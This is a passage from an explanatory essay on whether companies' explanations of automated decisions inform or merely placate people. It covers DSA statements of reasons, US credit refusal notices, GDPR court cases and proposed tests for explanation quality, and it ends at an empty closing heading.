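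The audits support the participants' doubts. The participants' satisfaction is weak evidence of the explanations' accuracy, because they were judging imagined situations. Even someone who understands algorithms would have to check their own history to notice that the explanation "You commented on similar videos" was false.

In interviews for *To Explain Or Not To Explain* (2025), Facebook users asked for short explanations without technical language. They most wanted an explanation when a recommendation was unfamiliar or didn't match their expectations. Generic reasons, such as the user being an adult in a certain country, help least in these cases because they can't explain why the user saw something unexpected.

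### Mistake or policy?

An audit can prove that an explanation is false or incomplete, but it rarely reveals why. Facebook might have shown the most common attribute because its designers thought a familiar reason would be easiest to understand, because rarer attributes unsettled people, or because advertisers preferred not to disclose their methods. The researchers would have seen the same 52 explanations whatever the reason.

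After the 2018 study, Facebook product manager Matt Hural told the news site Quartz that people had consistently said they preferred "a few reasons" that would help them adjust their settings. This is a fair argument against listing everything, and the later interviews partly support it. But it doesn't explain why Facebook picked the most common attribute, when a rarer one would have taken up no more space.

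Facebook said it was working to fix the locations. It defended the word "may" by saying that its advertising system also considers things the advertiser didn't choose. That would justify the word in a sentence about Facebook's own reasons, but the sentence users saw was about whom the advertiser wanted to reach, and the advertiser had not asked for any location.

Facebook responded to the concern that advertisers might hide their criteria by saying that it reviews every advertisement before it runs. Users would have to trust the quality of that review. Alan Mislove, who worked on both the 2018 study and the 2026 audit of TikTok, acknowledged that explaining why a user sees an advertisement is difficult, partly because the choice also depends on an auction between advertisers. Even an honest company would have had trouble explaining this in a few sentences.

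Facebook gave a reason for only one of the omissions, the missing data from brokers. A company representative had said that Facebook deliberately left this data off the page showing users what Facebook knew about them, because Facebook hadn't collected it. Yet Facebook let advertisers use the data to choose who saw their advertisements. After the study came out, Facebook stopped offering brokers' data for targeting.

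## What do people receive when the law requires reasons?

When Facebook began to explain its advertisements in 2014, it could largely decide what to include. For some decisions, the law sets out what the operator has to tell people.

| Decision | Law | What the operator owes |
|---|---|---|
| A platform removes a post or restricts an account | Article 17 of the EU's Digital Services Act | A statement of reasons, whether or not the user asks |
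| A lender refuses credit | US Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B | A notice with the main reasons, or with the right to ask for them |
| Software alone makes a decision with serious effects | Articles 15 and 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law | On request, meaningful information about the logic of the decision, and usually a way to contest it |

### Statements of reasons for removed posts

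A *statement of reasons* is the notice that an online service in the EU must send a user when it restricts their content or account because the content is illegal or breaks the service's own terms. Article 17 requires the statement to say what the restriction is and how long it lasts, which facts the platform relied on, whether it used automated means, which law or term it applied and why, and how to appeal. The statement must also be "as precise and specific as reasonably possible". *Towards More Granular Reasoning* (Ranucci, Leijten and Graus, 2026) points out that this phrase comes with no benchmark or guidance. Platforms therefore decide how much detail is enough.

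Online platforms also send a copy of each statement, without personal data, to a public database that the European Commission, the EU's executive, has run since September 2023. Most research on these statements uses the database, whose entries differ somewhat from what users see. For example, the database has no field for how to appeal, although the law requires platforms to tell users this. Users also know which post disappeared, which researchers can't tell from the database. A user's notice may therefore be somewhat better than a vague database entry suggests.

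Kaushal, van de Kerkhof and colleagues (2024), in *Automated Transparency*, analysed 131 million statements that platforms submitted over ten days in November 2023. Platforms cited their own terms in 99.8% of the statements and said that the content was illegal in only 0.2%. Ranucci and colleagues in one place read the 99.8% figure as the share of statements that use a catch-all category, but the database records that category in a separate field.

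A platform can cite its own terms and still give a specific reason. Google Shopping told many merchants that their product picture had a "promotional overlay", which breaches its terms, and the merchants could see exactly what to remove. LinkedIn and Pinterest say that when content breaks both the law and their terms, they report it under their terms. But citing the terms makes a decision harder to challenge, because the platform wrote them, interprets them and can change them, whereas a user can compare a claim of illegality with a law that parliament wrote.

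The text that platforms supply is vague. The form gives them up to 5,000 characters to describe the facts behind a decision, but Kaushal and colleagues found that most platforms used a template.

| Platform | What it wrote | How often |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook, as the rule broken | "This was a violation of sections 3.2 of our terms of service" | All statements citing its terms |
| TikTok, as the facts | "The decision was taken pursuant to own-initiative investigations" | 98.5% |
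| Google Shopping, as the facts | A paragraph listing the kinds of information it may consider | 99.5% |

Section 3.2 of Facebook's terms covers what users may share and do, so citing it does little to identify the violation. To state the facts behind their decisions, Facebook and Instagram used only two sentences between them, one for content and one for accounts. The content sentence was "This content was determined to violate terms of use", which is a placebic explanation because it would fit any post a platform removed. TikTok often named a specific rule, such as the one against harassment, but in 26% of cases it cited only its "Community Guidelines", the whole rulebook. Platforms left the form's optional field for a link to the rule empty 99.9% of the time.

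AliExpress, a shopping site, gave specific reasons, such as that a seller had selected the wrong brand name for a product. Its moderation was almost entirely automated, so a platform can automate moderation without being vague. But a wrong brand name is easier to describe than harassment, and a social network might reasonably need longer to explain why a joke broke its rules.

### Have the statements improved?

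Platforms had only just started submitting statements in November 2023, so some of these faults could have been temporary. *A Year of the DSA Transparency Database* (Shahi, Tessa and colleagues, 2025) examined 1.58 billion statements that eight social media platforms submitted between March and October 2024. Generic entries were still common, and platforms rarely filled in the optional fields. The study also looked at whether sudden bursts of moderation were related to that year's European elections, but mostly couldn't tell. On 10 May, for example, TikTok suspended a large number of accounts for operating outside the intended scope of its service, a reason too vague to show whether the elections were involved. The study could identify a link in September because LinkedIn had labelled a burst of removed comments as harmful to civic discourse or elections.

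Tessa, Amram and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Regulatory Oversight in Online Content Moderation*, likewise complain that platforms report a breach of their terms without saying which term was breached or why. They think the reporting system itself lets platforms formally comply while disclosing very little.

The Commission standardised the platforms' periodic transparency reports from July 2025, which made them easier to compare with the database. Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, compared the two for the second half of 2025, using 630 million statements. They counted the actions that platforms had taken on their own initiative for breaches of their terms, a number that should be the same in both sources.

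| Platform | Actions in its own report | Actions in the database |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 171.8 million | 183.9 million |
| YouTube, without advertisements | 30.0 million | 0.2 million |
| X | 20.9 million | None |
| Snapchat | 19.8 million | 0.7 million |
| LinkedIn | 4.0 million | 0.2 million |

A platform may have notified users but failed to file the copies, or filed them under another heading, so these gaps don't prove that millions of users got no reasons. Snapchat recorded far more actions that followed a complaint in the database than in its report.

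The entries about automation are more troubling, because Article 17 entitles users to know about automation in decisions that affect them. X marked nearly all its decisions as not automated, although it made them almost instantly. Facebook and Instagram described extensive automated moderation in their reports but marked no statement as fully automated. If the notices to users match the database, X in particular may be telling people that a person judged their post when software did. Users who believe a person has already reviewed their post may see less point in appealing.

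Ranucci and colleagues partly blame the Commission's form. Platforms must choose one of 17 categories for each decision, and the list is the same for a social network, a shop and an encyclopedia. The catch-all category, "other violation of provider's terms and conditions", has subcategories for nudity, age restrictions and forbidden goods, which overlap with specific categories on child protection and unsafe products. A platform can therefore choose the less informative of two true descriptions without breaking any rule. Ranucci and colleagues also used a language model to sort 447 documents of platforms' terms into the categories, but a human reader agreed with fewer than a third of its labels, so the overlap in the published form is stronger evidence. That overlap can't explain why Facebook writes the same sentence every time in a free-text field.

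### A claim for $1.87

One user has tested Article 17 in court. In 2023, X made the account of Danny Mekić, a legal academic and privacy activist in Amsterdam, harder for others to find and see. X didn't tell him, and users call this kind of hidden restriction a shadow ban. When he pursued the matter, X wrote to him that it had restricted his account because of a single post. According to the English translation of the judgment published by Columbia Global Freedom of Expression (2024), X added in the letter that it had looked again, found that the post didn't break its rules, and lifted the restriction.

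Mekić sued under a procedure for small claims. X argued that Article 17 didn't apply because it had restricted his whole account and not just the post. Under that reading, a harsher penalty would have required less explanation. The Amsterdam District Court disagreed and ruled for Mekić in July 2024. Leerssen (2024), in *The DSA's first shadow banning case*, describes it as the first ruling he knew of on shadow banning and the duty to state reasons, and the first award of damages under the Act. *Shadowbanned on X*, a note on the case, gives the claim as $1.87 for the time his account was restricted. The court also ordered X to give him a proper point of contact, because X's help centre didn't let users communicate with the company effectively.

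A day earlier, the European Audiovisual Observatory reports, the same court had ordered X to answer Mekić's GDPR requests for his data or pay €4,000 for each day it failed to. X had given him about 10% of the data it held, citing possible company secrets. MLex's *X must grant user access to his own data* (April 2026) reported that the appeal court had upheld his right to all of it.

The duty to give reasons exposed a mistake by X, which had hidden an account over a post it later accepted was within its rules. But exposing it took a legal academic more than two years of litigation. An ordinary user would probably not notice a shadow ban, and a user who receives no statement of reasons has nothing to dispute.

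### Two clicks and a text box

The Commission has so far pressed Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, about how users complain. In October 2025 it announced its preliminary view that Meta had broken the Digital Services Act in two ways that concern ordinary users, by making illegal content hard to report and by not letting people challenge moderation decisions effectively (European Commission, *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok and Meta in breach of their transparency obligations*, 2025). The legal association SCL's summary, *European Commission finds TikTok and Meta in breach of their transparency obligations*, says that Meta used dark patterns in its reporting forms. People who appealed couldn't explain why they disagreed or attach evidence.

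On 30 November 2026, the European Commission made Meta's proposed changes legally binding, according to its *Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*. Meta has four months to carry them out. The Brussels Times describes the changes in *Meta commits to binding EU reporting measures* (2026). Users will reach the reporting tool in two clicks instead of 11 to 20. Meta will remove language that the Commission called "emotionally manipulative", such as messages suggesting that people consult a lawyer before reporting anything. People who appeal will get a text box and can attach up to three files. The Commission closed these two parts of its case, but others, including one on misleading advertising, continue.

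These changes remove some obstacles, but as described, they don't change what Meta writes in its statements of reasons. A user who learns only that a post broke section 3.2 will have little to write in the text box. Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues (2026), in *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance*, note that the Commission can fine platforms up to 6% of their worldwide turnover, and that it has fined X €120 million in a case that included deceptive blue check marks for "verified" accounts.

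### Notices of refused credit

Since the 1970s, US law has required lenders that refuse credit to give the applicant reasons, in what is called an *adverse action notice*. Congress wanted the notice to discourage discrimination, because a lender that has to state a reason needs to have one, and to let applicants correct mistakes and learn how to improve. The lender must normally notify the applicant within 30 days of receiving a complete application.

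Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, is far more definite than Article 17 about what counts as a reason. A lender must give specific reasons, and they must be the principal ones. It may not simply say that the applicant didn't meet its internal standards or score high enough. Svea Ekonomi's answer to the Finnish applicant, that a scoring service had rated him by statistical methods, would have been inadequate in the United States on that ground alone.

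The official commentary on the regulation suggests that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant. It also lets the lender name a factor without explaining how it counted against the applicant, so the lender can write "length of residence" and leave the applicant to guess whether four years was too short. But the lender must name the factors that actually mattered, even if applicants will find them odd.

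Lenders can copy a model form that comes with the regulation. It lists about two dozen reasons, such as "income insufficient for amount of credit requested" and "unable to verify employment", and has a line for anything else. The checklist makes notices consistent and easy to produce, but lenders may be tempted to tick the closest match instead of stating their actual reason. In *Fischl v. General Motors Acceptance Corporation* (1983), the lender had told an applicant that his credit references were insufficient, when its real objection was that his credit history was too short. A federal appeals court held that this explanation was inadequate, even though the wording came from the model form.

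### Which reasons reach the applicant

A lender that scores applicants on many factors needs a method for picking the principal ones. The commentary accepts various methods and describes two. The lender can compare the applicant's points for each factor with the average for people who only just passed or for all applicants. In both cases, it reports the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below that average.

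These methods can give different answers. Take the hypothetical lender's applicant with 50 points, and suppose that the averages are as follows.

| | Income | Time at address | Missed payments | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The applicant | 60 | 20 | −30 | 50 |
| Average of people who just passed | 80 | 30 | −5 | 105 |
| Average of all applicants | 90 | 35 | −12 | 113 |

Compared with people who just passed, the applicant fell short by 20 points for income, 10 for time at the address and 25 for missed payments, so missed payments are listed first. Compared with all applicants, the shortfalls are 30, 15 and 18, so income is listed first. This hardly matters when the lender can list all three factors, but when there are 200 factors and room for only four, the method of comparison determines which ones the applicant hears about. The lender can choose a method that suits it, though it would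 have trouble defending a different method for each letter.

Complex models make it harder to select the reasons. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the US regulator for consumer credit, addressed such models in two circulars. The first, from May 2022, says that a lender can't excuse a vague notice by saying that its technology is too complicated to understand. A lender that can't give specific and accurate reasons for a model's credit decisions can't lawfully use the model to make them. The circular adds that post-hoc explanations only approximate a model and that lenders must be able to check their accuracy, which may not be possible for the models that are hardest to interpret.

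The second circular, from September 2023, deals with the checklist. A lender whose algorithm refuses someone because of their profession can't tick "income insufficient", even though profession and income may be related. A lender that cuts a credit limit because of where or what the customer buys would likely have to say more than "purchasing history". These examples resemble the clerk's screen in the earlier section, where the bank showed a respectable reason in place of the embarrassing one.

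Political backing for such guidance has weakened, and in May 2025 the bureau withdrew 67 guidance documents at once. But a circular only states how the bureau interprets the law. Lenders must still give specific, accurate reasons under the Act and Regulation B, whichever circulars the bureau keeps. Guidance mainly affects how likely the bureau is to pursue a lender for a bad notice, and refused applicants can also sue.

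### Do the notices help applicants?

Lenders have long sent notices explaining why they refused credit, but there is little direct evidence of what people get from them. The notices are probably most useful for finding errors. When a refusal is based on a credit report, another law requires the lender to name the agency that supplied it and to tell the applicant that they can get a free copy and dispute mistakes. In a 2013 Federal Trade Commission study, about 1,000 people checked their credit reports. One in five had an error that an agency corrected after a dispute, and about one in ten had their credit score change as a result. But the researchers helped the participants, who hadn't all just been refused credit, so the study doesn't show how many people find mistakes because of a notice.

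The notices are weaker as advice because they only list factors. "Length of residence," for example, gives the applicant no target. The step-by-step programme for rejected Apple Card applicants went well beyond what the law requires.

The duty covers refusals, so a customer who accepts a card with a low limit usually has no automatic right to an explanation. Many of the people who complained about the Apple Card were in this position, with limits that seemed unfair.

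### A right to know the logic

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, restricts decisions, in credit or any other field, that software makes alone and that have legal or similarly serious effects. Where it allows them, for instance because a contract requires one, the person can usually give their view, contest the result and ask for a human to intervene. Article 15 lets the person ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". For years it was unclear how much information that required. The German authorities applied Article 15 when they fined companies in Berlin and Hamburg for giving refused card applicants only general information.

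In February 2025, the EU's highest court ruled on how much a firm must tell a person about an automated credit assessment. A mobile phone company in Austria had refused a customer, whom the judgment calls CK, a €10-a-month contract because of an automated assessment by the firm Dun & Bradstreet. Her credit score was good, according to the blog post *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025). She asked how the firm had assessed her, complained to the data protection authority, and won. The firm still didn't give her a satisfactory account, and when she tried to enforce the decision, the city authority in Vienna refused, saying the firm had already told her enough. A Viennese court then asked the EU court how much the firm had to tell her.

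In *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that an explanation of an automated decision must enable the affected person to understand and challenge it.

An operator can send someone a complex algorithm or a detailed account of every step in the calculation, but this doesn't explain the decision, because the recipient can't follow it. Chromik and colleagues would call this information overload.

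A general description of credit scoring isn't enough. According to CDBF's *The credit scoring company must not disclose its algorithm*, the firm has to explain the procedure and principles it applied in practice, and the person has to be able to tell which of their data it used and how. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell someone how far different personal data would have changed the result, which is a counterfactual explanation. It added that complexity doesn't release an operator from the duty to explain.

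Dun & Bradstreet had also relied on trade secrets. An operator can still do so, but it must now give the disputed information to the authority or court, which weighs the two sides' interests and decides, according to MLex's *Individuals must get understandable information on credit-score workings, top EU court says* (2025). The EU court also rejected an Austrian rule that generally denied people access whenever disclosure would endanger a business secret. The required review is much the same as the test proposed earlier for telling a genuine secret from a pretext.

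The judgment requires operators to explain what they actually did, which is a problem for those that would rather justify a decision than explain it. This duty is hard to reconcile with Gillian Hadfield's view that a legitimate reason is enough even if it wasn't the real one. Post-hoc explanations may not satisfy the duty either, and later cases will have to settle whether a close imitation of the real model is enough.

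The court suggested counterfactuals but didn't say who chooses among the true ones, so the operator can cherry-pick. A woman told only how a higher income would have affected the decision could argue that she still can't tell which of her data the lender used. She ought to win under this judgment, but she would first have to suspect that the explanation was incomplete.

### Drivers against Uber and Ola

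Before that judgment, the Amsterdam appeal court had shown that the same articles could help workers. In April 2023 it ruled on claims by drivers for the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola. Some had lost access to Uber's app after its system flagged them for fraud, and had received little more than a general accusation. Others wanted to know how the companies set fares, allocated rides or rated drivers.

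Uber answered that its staff had reviewed the dismissals, so software hadn't decided alone and Article 22 didn't apply. The court examined what the staff had done and concluded that their involvement in these cases was little more than symbolic, because Uber hadn't shown that the reviewers could really influence the result. Ola had calculated a fraud score for each driver and automatically deducted money from drivers' pay. The court ordered the companies to explain decisions of this kind, including the factors that the software used, and rejected trade secrecy as a reason to withhold them.

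In October 2023 another court in Amsterdam found that, despite the earlier order, Uber still hadn't given two of the dismissed drivers adequate information, and required it to pay €584,000 in penalties.

The ruling on human review matters well beyond taxis because an operator can avoid Article 22 by putting an employee between the software and the affected person. The German loan consultants described earlier were in roughly that position, since they had to deliver decisions they couldn't easily overrule. This tactic fails if a court asks what the employee could have changed. But the driver or borrower has to get to court first, and until then the company can tell them that a person decided.

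### The right that the AI Act adds

Article 86 of the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act covers certain decisions based on "high-risk" AI systems, a legal category that includes many systems for hiring and for scoring borrowers. The affected person can ask what part the system played and what "the main elements of the decision taken" were (quoted in *Record Sufficiency*, 2026). The duty to explain applies even when software didn't decide alone, so an employer or a bank can't avoid it by adding a human reviewer.

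The EU AI Act set 2 August 2026 as the start date for the right to an explanation in Article 86 and for most of its rules on high-risk systems. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing those rules to as late as December 2027 for the kinds of system that Article 86 covers. The right applies only if a system counts as high-risk, so delaying the rules would effectively delay the right too.

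"Main elements of the decision" could mean the facts that determined the outcome or just a list of the categories of information the bank considered. The EU court's reading of "meaningful information" would be a natural guide, but operators will probably start with the less demanding interpretation, as they did under the GDPR.

### Is a duty to explain only a formality?

Most of the evidence above could be cited to argue that legal duties produce symbolic compliance. Facebook sent one sentence for every breach of its terms, lenders tick boxes, and an authority in Vienna accepted an explanation that would probably have failed the EU court's standard. Platforms were still filing generic statements a year after researchers first criticised them.

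A few people did get something because of the legal duty to give reasons. Mekić learned that X had restricted him over a harmless post. Two drivers got a court to scrutinize Uber's claim that people had made the decision. CK's case established what anyone in the EU can ask of a credit scoring firm. None of them would have had a case if the law had only encouraged companies to give reasons.

The database and the court cases cover different groups, so their evidence doesn't really conflict. The database covers millions of people who received whatever the operator found convenient to send. The court cases cover the very few who challenged what they received, several of whom had a union, a specialist lawyer or legal training of their own. The cases therefore can't be used to estimate how often a duty to explain helps people. The duty still has value despite the templates, because it is what made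 a bad answer unlawful.

A company also has more reason to worry about a regulator that reads letters in bulk than about a few determined people. The $1.87 X owed Mekić won't have affected X's decisions, but the German fines were at least large enough for a finance company's managers to notice.

The wording of a duty also seems to matter. Anyone can check whether Meta's reporting tool is two clicks away. Regulation B's ban on "you did not reach the required score" is nearly as easy to apply, because an inspector only has to read the letter, though the letter won't show whether the reason is true. The standard "as precise and specific as reasonably possible" can't be checked this way until a court or the Commission says which sentences fall short of it, and "This content was determined to violate terms of use" would be an easy first example.

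## How can one tell an informative explanation from a placating one?

A sentence that would fit every refusal is easy to recognise as empty, but most placating explanations are harder to spot because they contain something true. Researchers have proposed several tests that help identify them. An affected person can apply some to a single letter, while others require many letters or access to the operator's system.

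### Comparing it with an empty explanation

People who get an informative explanation should do better than people who get a placebic one. Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025), in *Beyond Satisfaction*, tested this with 189 Americans, who had to choose the best age for imaginary people to start claiming a Social Security pension. Participants practised on ten cases and then took a test of ten more without help. During practice, a third saw the right answers with no explanation. Another third got placebic explanations, such as "Filing at 70 produces the most benefits in the long run". The rest got informative ones, such as that someone with a long lifespan should claim later to get higher monthly payments.

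In the test, people who had seen real explanations were wrong by 2.5 years on average, compared with 3.1 years for the placebic group and 2.9 for the group without explanations. Yet both groups given explanations were equally satisfied with the software. The advantage of real explanations over none was less certain, since it was statistically significant for the bonuses people earned but not for the average error. *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025), an earlier study by the same group, used chess puzzles and also found that scores differed between real and placebic explanations while satisfaction didn't.

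A lender could run such a test with volunteers who imagine that it has refused them a loan. Some would read its usual letter and others a version with filler in place of the reasons. They would then answer questions that have right answers, such as "Would you have got the loan if you had earned £5,000 more?" Someone other than the lender should write the questions, because a selective explanation can easily beat an empty one on questions about the reasons it gives. The bank customer who learned about a missed payment but not about the postcode rule would do well on questions about missed payments.

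*Quality Without Usefulness* also compared real texts with placebo texts, but it used language models as judges in place of human readers, so it is only indirect evidence about people. In one experiment, the explanations seemed to make the judges worse at noticing when a prediction was unreliable because the case was unlike the predictive model's training data.

### Swapping the decision and comparing cases

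An applicant who is refused a loan can check how much of the refusal letter would still be true if the lender had approved the loan. A purpose explanation such as "We score applications so that we lend responsibly" would still be true, so it fails this test. A stricter test is how much of the letter would also be true of other refused applicants. "Your income was too low" wouldn't fit an approval, but the lender could send it to thousands of people.

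*Record Sufficiency* applies the stricter version to 25 real statements of reasons, each from a different platform. It treats text as generic if it would be equally true of any decision of the same type on the same ground. In 18, the platform never explained in its own words why the item broke the rule. The number rises to 24 if the platform has to state a fact about that particular item. A language model graded the statements and the author checked the grades, but no second person graded them independently.

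*Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations* (2022) uses two measurements to compare cases. One is sufficiency, the score that Zhou and Joachims used on criminal records. The other is consistency, which requires that everyone who gets the same explanation also gets the same decision.

A lender can score perfectly on consistency by sending the same empty letter to everyone it refuses, since everyone who gets the letter has been refused. The letter would score worse on sufficiency. If its reason is "We considered your income", which applies to all applicants, and the lender refuses 40% of them, the reason scores only 0.40. But Zhou and Joachims found that honest short reasons often score poorly too. Nobody can calculate either score from one letter.

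### Facts that people can check

To correct an error, a person needs the values the operator recorded, not just the names of the factors. An applicant can check "We recorded an income of £36,000" against a payslip, but can't check an explanation that only lists "income". Whether an explanation gives the recorded values is easy to see, and this is probably the most useful test for someone whose records contain a mistake.

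A lender's letter can be full of correct facts and still leave out the decisive one. Applicants also can't check the lender's guesses about them. Even a complete and accurate list of facts doesn't show that the lender's rule is fair.

### Advice that works

Cheon, Friedler and Ustun (2024), in *Feature Responsiveness Scores*, measure whether people could act on the factors in a refusal notice. For each fact about an applicant, they calculate the share of possible changes to that fact that would reverse the refusal:

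$$\mu_j(x) = \Pr\big(f(x+a)=\text{approval} \mid a \in A_j(x)\big)$$

Here *x* is the applicant's facts, *f* is the model, and *A* is the set of changes the applicant could make to fact *j*, including any knock-on effects. In their example, a 24-year-old has three loans and no guarantor. The model would approve this person with two loans or none but, oddly, not with one, so the number of loans scores 2/3. Finding a guarantor would always work, so it scores 1. Age scores 0 because nobody can change it.

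Cheon and colleagues trained a simple model on the records of 5,842 people from a public lending dataset. Of the people it refused, 41% could have been approved by changing one fact, 37% would have had to change several at once, and 22% could have done nothing. For 77% of refused people, a SHAP list of the four most important factors included none that would have worked by itself. This includes the 59% who had no such factor, but even among the other 41%, the list included one only slightly more than half the time.

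Even when changing a factor would get an applicant approved, naming it can still mislead them if the lender doesn't say how much to change it, or in which direction. With a more complex model and another set of records, an applicant using 99% of their available credit would have been approved at 66% but not at 55%. Another applicant earned 4,100 a month, and the only change in income that would have got them the loan was a drop of at least 581.

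This test can conflict with honesty, because the true reason may be something the person can't change. Cheon and colleagues suggest withholding explanations from people who can do nothing to reverse their refusal, and notifying developers or regulators instead. That would save those people wasted effort. But someone refused a loan because of their age or mother tongue would then get no reason, although they may have the strongest grounds to complain.

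*Evaluating Actionability in Explainable AI* (Mansi, Kim and Riedl, 2026) uses a broader idea of action. The researchers interviewed nine doctors and five teachers about imaginary AI systems that recommended drug doses or computer science courses. They listed 12 kinds of information that the interviewees wanted and 60 actions they would take in response. They propose that designers state in advance what action each piece of information should lead to, and then check whether people take it. A lender might print the income it has on record so that applicants can compare it with their payslips, and then count how many report an error.

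The interviewees also wanted to know how to get help and what would happen once they asked for it. One teacher, shown that a system was 95% accurate, wondered what people in the other 5% could do about their results.

Half of the 60 distinct actions are mental, such as understanding the model or setting expectations, and these made up about four-fifths of all the actions the researchers counted. One doctor's action was "I think I would trust the application more." If gaining trust counts as an action, a letter that only placates the applicant would count as highly actionable. For refused applicants, it would be safer to count only actions that could correct the decision or improve the next one. The doctors and teachers were imagining decisions about other people, so a study of affected people might produce a different list.

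### Counting appeals

Successful appeals are better evidence that explanations are informative than satisfaction is, but their number can be misleading. A lender may have few successful appeals because it makes few mistakes or because its letters hide them.

An independent reviewer could tell informative explanations from placating ones by re-examining a random sample of loan refusals. Suppose the reviewer checks 1,000 refusals and finds that 50 were wrong, but only 5 of those 50 applicants had appealed. Under the lender's current letters and appeal procedure, nine out of ten wrongly refused applicants don't appeal. If 20 out of 50 wrongly refused applicants appeal after the lender rewrites its letter, the new letter is probably more informative, even if applicants like it less. People may also fail to appeal because they lack time or money, so the lender should compare the letters under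 the same appeal procedure.

### Was the method fixed beforehand?

To guard against cherry-picking, an auditor would ask for a dated copy of the operator's whole procedure for choosing explanations and rerun it on some cases. Hinns and colleagues regard frequent ties between explanations as a warning sign, because the ranking criterion then does very little to determine which one is chosen.

An applicant can't apply this test to a letter, and a procedure that passes it can still be a bad one.

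### Two notices for one refusal

Suppose the hypothetical lender with the points system refuses an applicant who earns £56,000, because an employee mistyped the income as £36,000. The lender could send this notice:

> We are sorry that we cannot offer you a loan this time. We assess every application with a proven statistical model, which considers factors such as income and payment history, so that we lend responsibly. You can improve your chances by paying your bills on time.

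Or it could send this one:

> Our scoring software refused your loan because you scored 62 points and we require 100. We recorded an income of £36,000 (72 points), four years at your address (20 points) and one missed payment (minus 30 points). With an income of £55,000 you would have got the loan. If any of these facts is wrong, you can write to our appeals team within 30 days. A member of staff who can approve the loan will check your evidence.

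| Test | Placating notice | Informative notice |
|---|---|---|
| Beats an empty explanation | Probably not | Probably |
| Reasons would change if the lender had approved the loan | No | Yes |
| Contains facts to check | None | Three |
| Offers something to do | An easy step that wouldn't be enough | A hard step, and an appeal |
| Similar cases get the same reasons | Yes, because everyone does | Yes, if the lender applies its points evenly |
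| Method fixed beforehand | Yes, if the lender uses one template | Impossible to tell from the letter |

The tests differ most on whether the applicant can act on the notice. Most people can pay bills on time, but few can raise their income from £36,000 to £55,000, so people asked "Does this letter give you something you can do?" might well favour the placating notice. But without the missed payment, this applicant would still have scored only 92, too low for the loan. The informative notice is worth more because the applicant can see that the income is wrong and appeal. With the correct figure, the score is 112 + 20 − 30 = 102, which is enough.

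The placating notice also does well on the tests of similar cases and fixed methods, because uniform explanations pass them more easily. Those tests are useful only for explanations that have already passed the tests of content.

A dishonest lender could copy the style of the informative notice. It could secretly subtract 40 points for the applicant's postcode and hide them in the deduction for the missed payment, listing 70 points instead of 30. The figures would still add up to the real total of 22, so the applicant could find nothing wrong with the letter. A neighbour in another postcode, whose letter listed a 30-point deduction for a missed payment, could expose the lie.

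### Ten questions for a decision record

An operator's own record of a decision matters too, because the notice, the appeal and any later audit depend on it. *Record Sufficiency* (November 2026) proposes a standard for such records. A sufficient record is true, and people can use it, together with any items it refers to but nothing else, to explain the decision, learn what they may rely on it for, work it out again (or see exactly why that's impossible), and challenge it. The paper derives ten questions from these four uses. Its examples are a label in a dataset, a photograph for a campaign and a change in a register of clinical trials, but the questions also suit a refused loan.

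| Question | Does the informative notice contain the answer? |
|---|---|
| What was claimed, and by whom? | Yes, the applicant asked for a loan |
| Why was the matter not already settled? | No |
| On what material did someone decide it? | Yes, three recorded facts |
| Who or what decided? | Yes, the scoring software |
| Under which rule, and how did it apply? | Yes, the points and the threshold |
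| What was the result, and where and for how long does it hold? | Partly, since it doesn't cover when the applicant may try again |
| What does the result not establish? | No, for example that the applicant can't afford the loan |
| What must stay true for the result to hold? | Partly, since an error in the facts would reopen it |
| Can someone work the decision out again? | Yes, by adding up the points |
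| On what grounds and where can someone challenge it? | Yes |

The placating notice contains an answer to the first question and little else. The informative notice lacks answers to the second and seventh questions. The second matters less here because it applies to decisions that involve judgement, and this lender only added up points. The seventh matters more because other people may treat a refusal as proof that someone is bad with money.

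Software can check that a record's fields are filled in and don't contradict each other, but only a reader can judge whether the answers are specific enough to use. One platform in the sample had filled the required field for the facts with the French word for "empty". Checking that the answers are true requires evidence from outside the record. The paper demonstrates this with a record rewritten so that people who had disagreed seemed unanimous. The false version passed every automatic check, and only a log kept by someone else could have exposed it.

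The paper treats whether an explanation is informative as separate from whether the decision was right. A sufficient record of a wrong decision lets someone find the mistake, as the mistyped income shows. The author hasn't tested whether readers can use such records better than ordinary ones.

### Checks that don't rely on the operator's account

An auditor can look for discrimination in outcomes without reading explanations, as the New York regulator did with the Apple Card. Such an audit is worse at measuring mistaken refusals, because nobody knows whether a refused applicant would have repaid the loan.

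Explanations can make an audit faster. In the experiments in *XAudit* (2022), they considerably reduced the average number of queries an auditor had to put to a model. But the paper leaves incorrect explanations to later research, and an auditor who relies on the operator's explanations again depends on the operator's honesty.

Affected people can also pool their letters to check the explanations. In *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024) calculated how much data this takes when each explanation is a simple rule that supposedly holds for people similar to the recipient. The pool has to include several people to whom the same rule applies. If a rule covers only people who match on twenty yes-or-no facts, there are more than a million possible combinations. If all are equally common, a pool of 1,000 people would have about a one-in-a-thousand chance of including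 a match for a given applicant.

Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg conclude that groups of users can never audit such explanations when a model uses many facts, and that an auditor needs access to the model. That is too pessimistic for simple systems, since two neighbours could expose the lender that lied about its points. Their proof also doesn't cover SHAP. Users who pool their explanations can discover other problems, such as a company sending everyone the same paragraph, and what they find may give a regulator a reason to demand the model.

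A lender could also file its procedure for choosing explanations with a regulator before sending any letters, and the regulator could rerun the procedure on randomly chosen cases. Or the regulator could write the procedure, for instance by requiring every lender to measure lost points against the same comparison group. Such a rule would fit some models badly, but it would give lenders less freedom to choose a convenient procedure. Using models that people can read directly would reduce that freedom further.

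An individual's most direct remedy is a review by a person with the power to change the decision. Oxford Law Blogs (2018) points out that an operator must know its own criteria before it can tell anyone what they are. A reviewer must know them too, because repeating the software's score can't correct a decision. The Uber case showed that a company may employ reviewers who have little influence. An outside inspector could test for this by slipping in cases with known errors, such as a mistyped income, and counting how many the reviewers correct.

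### Judging outcomes instead of explanations

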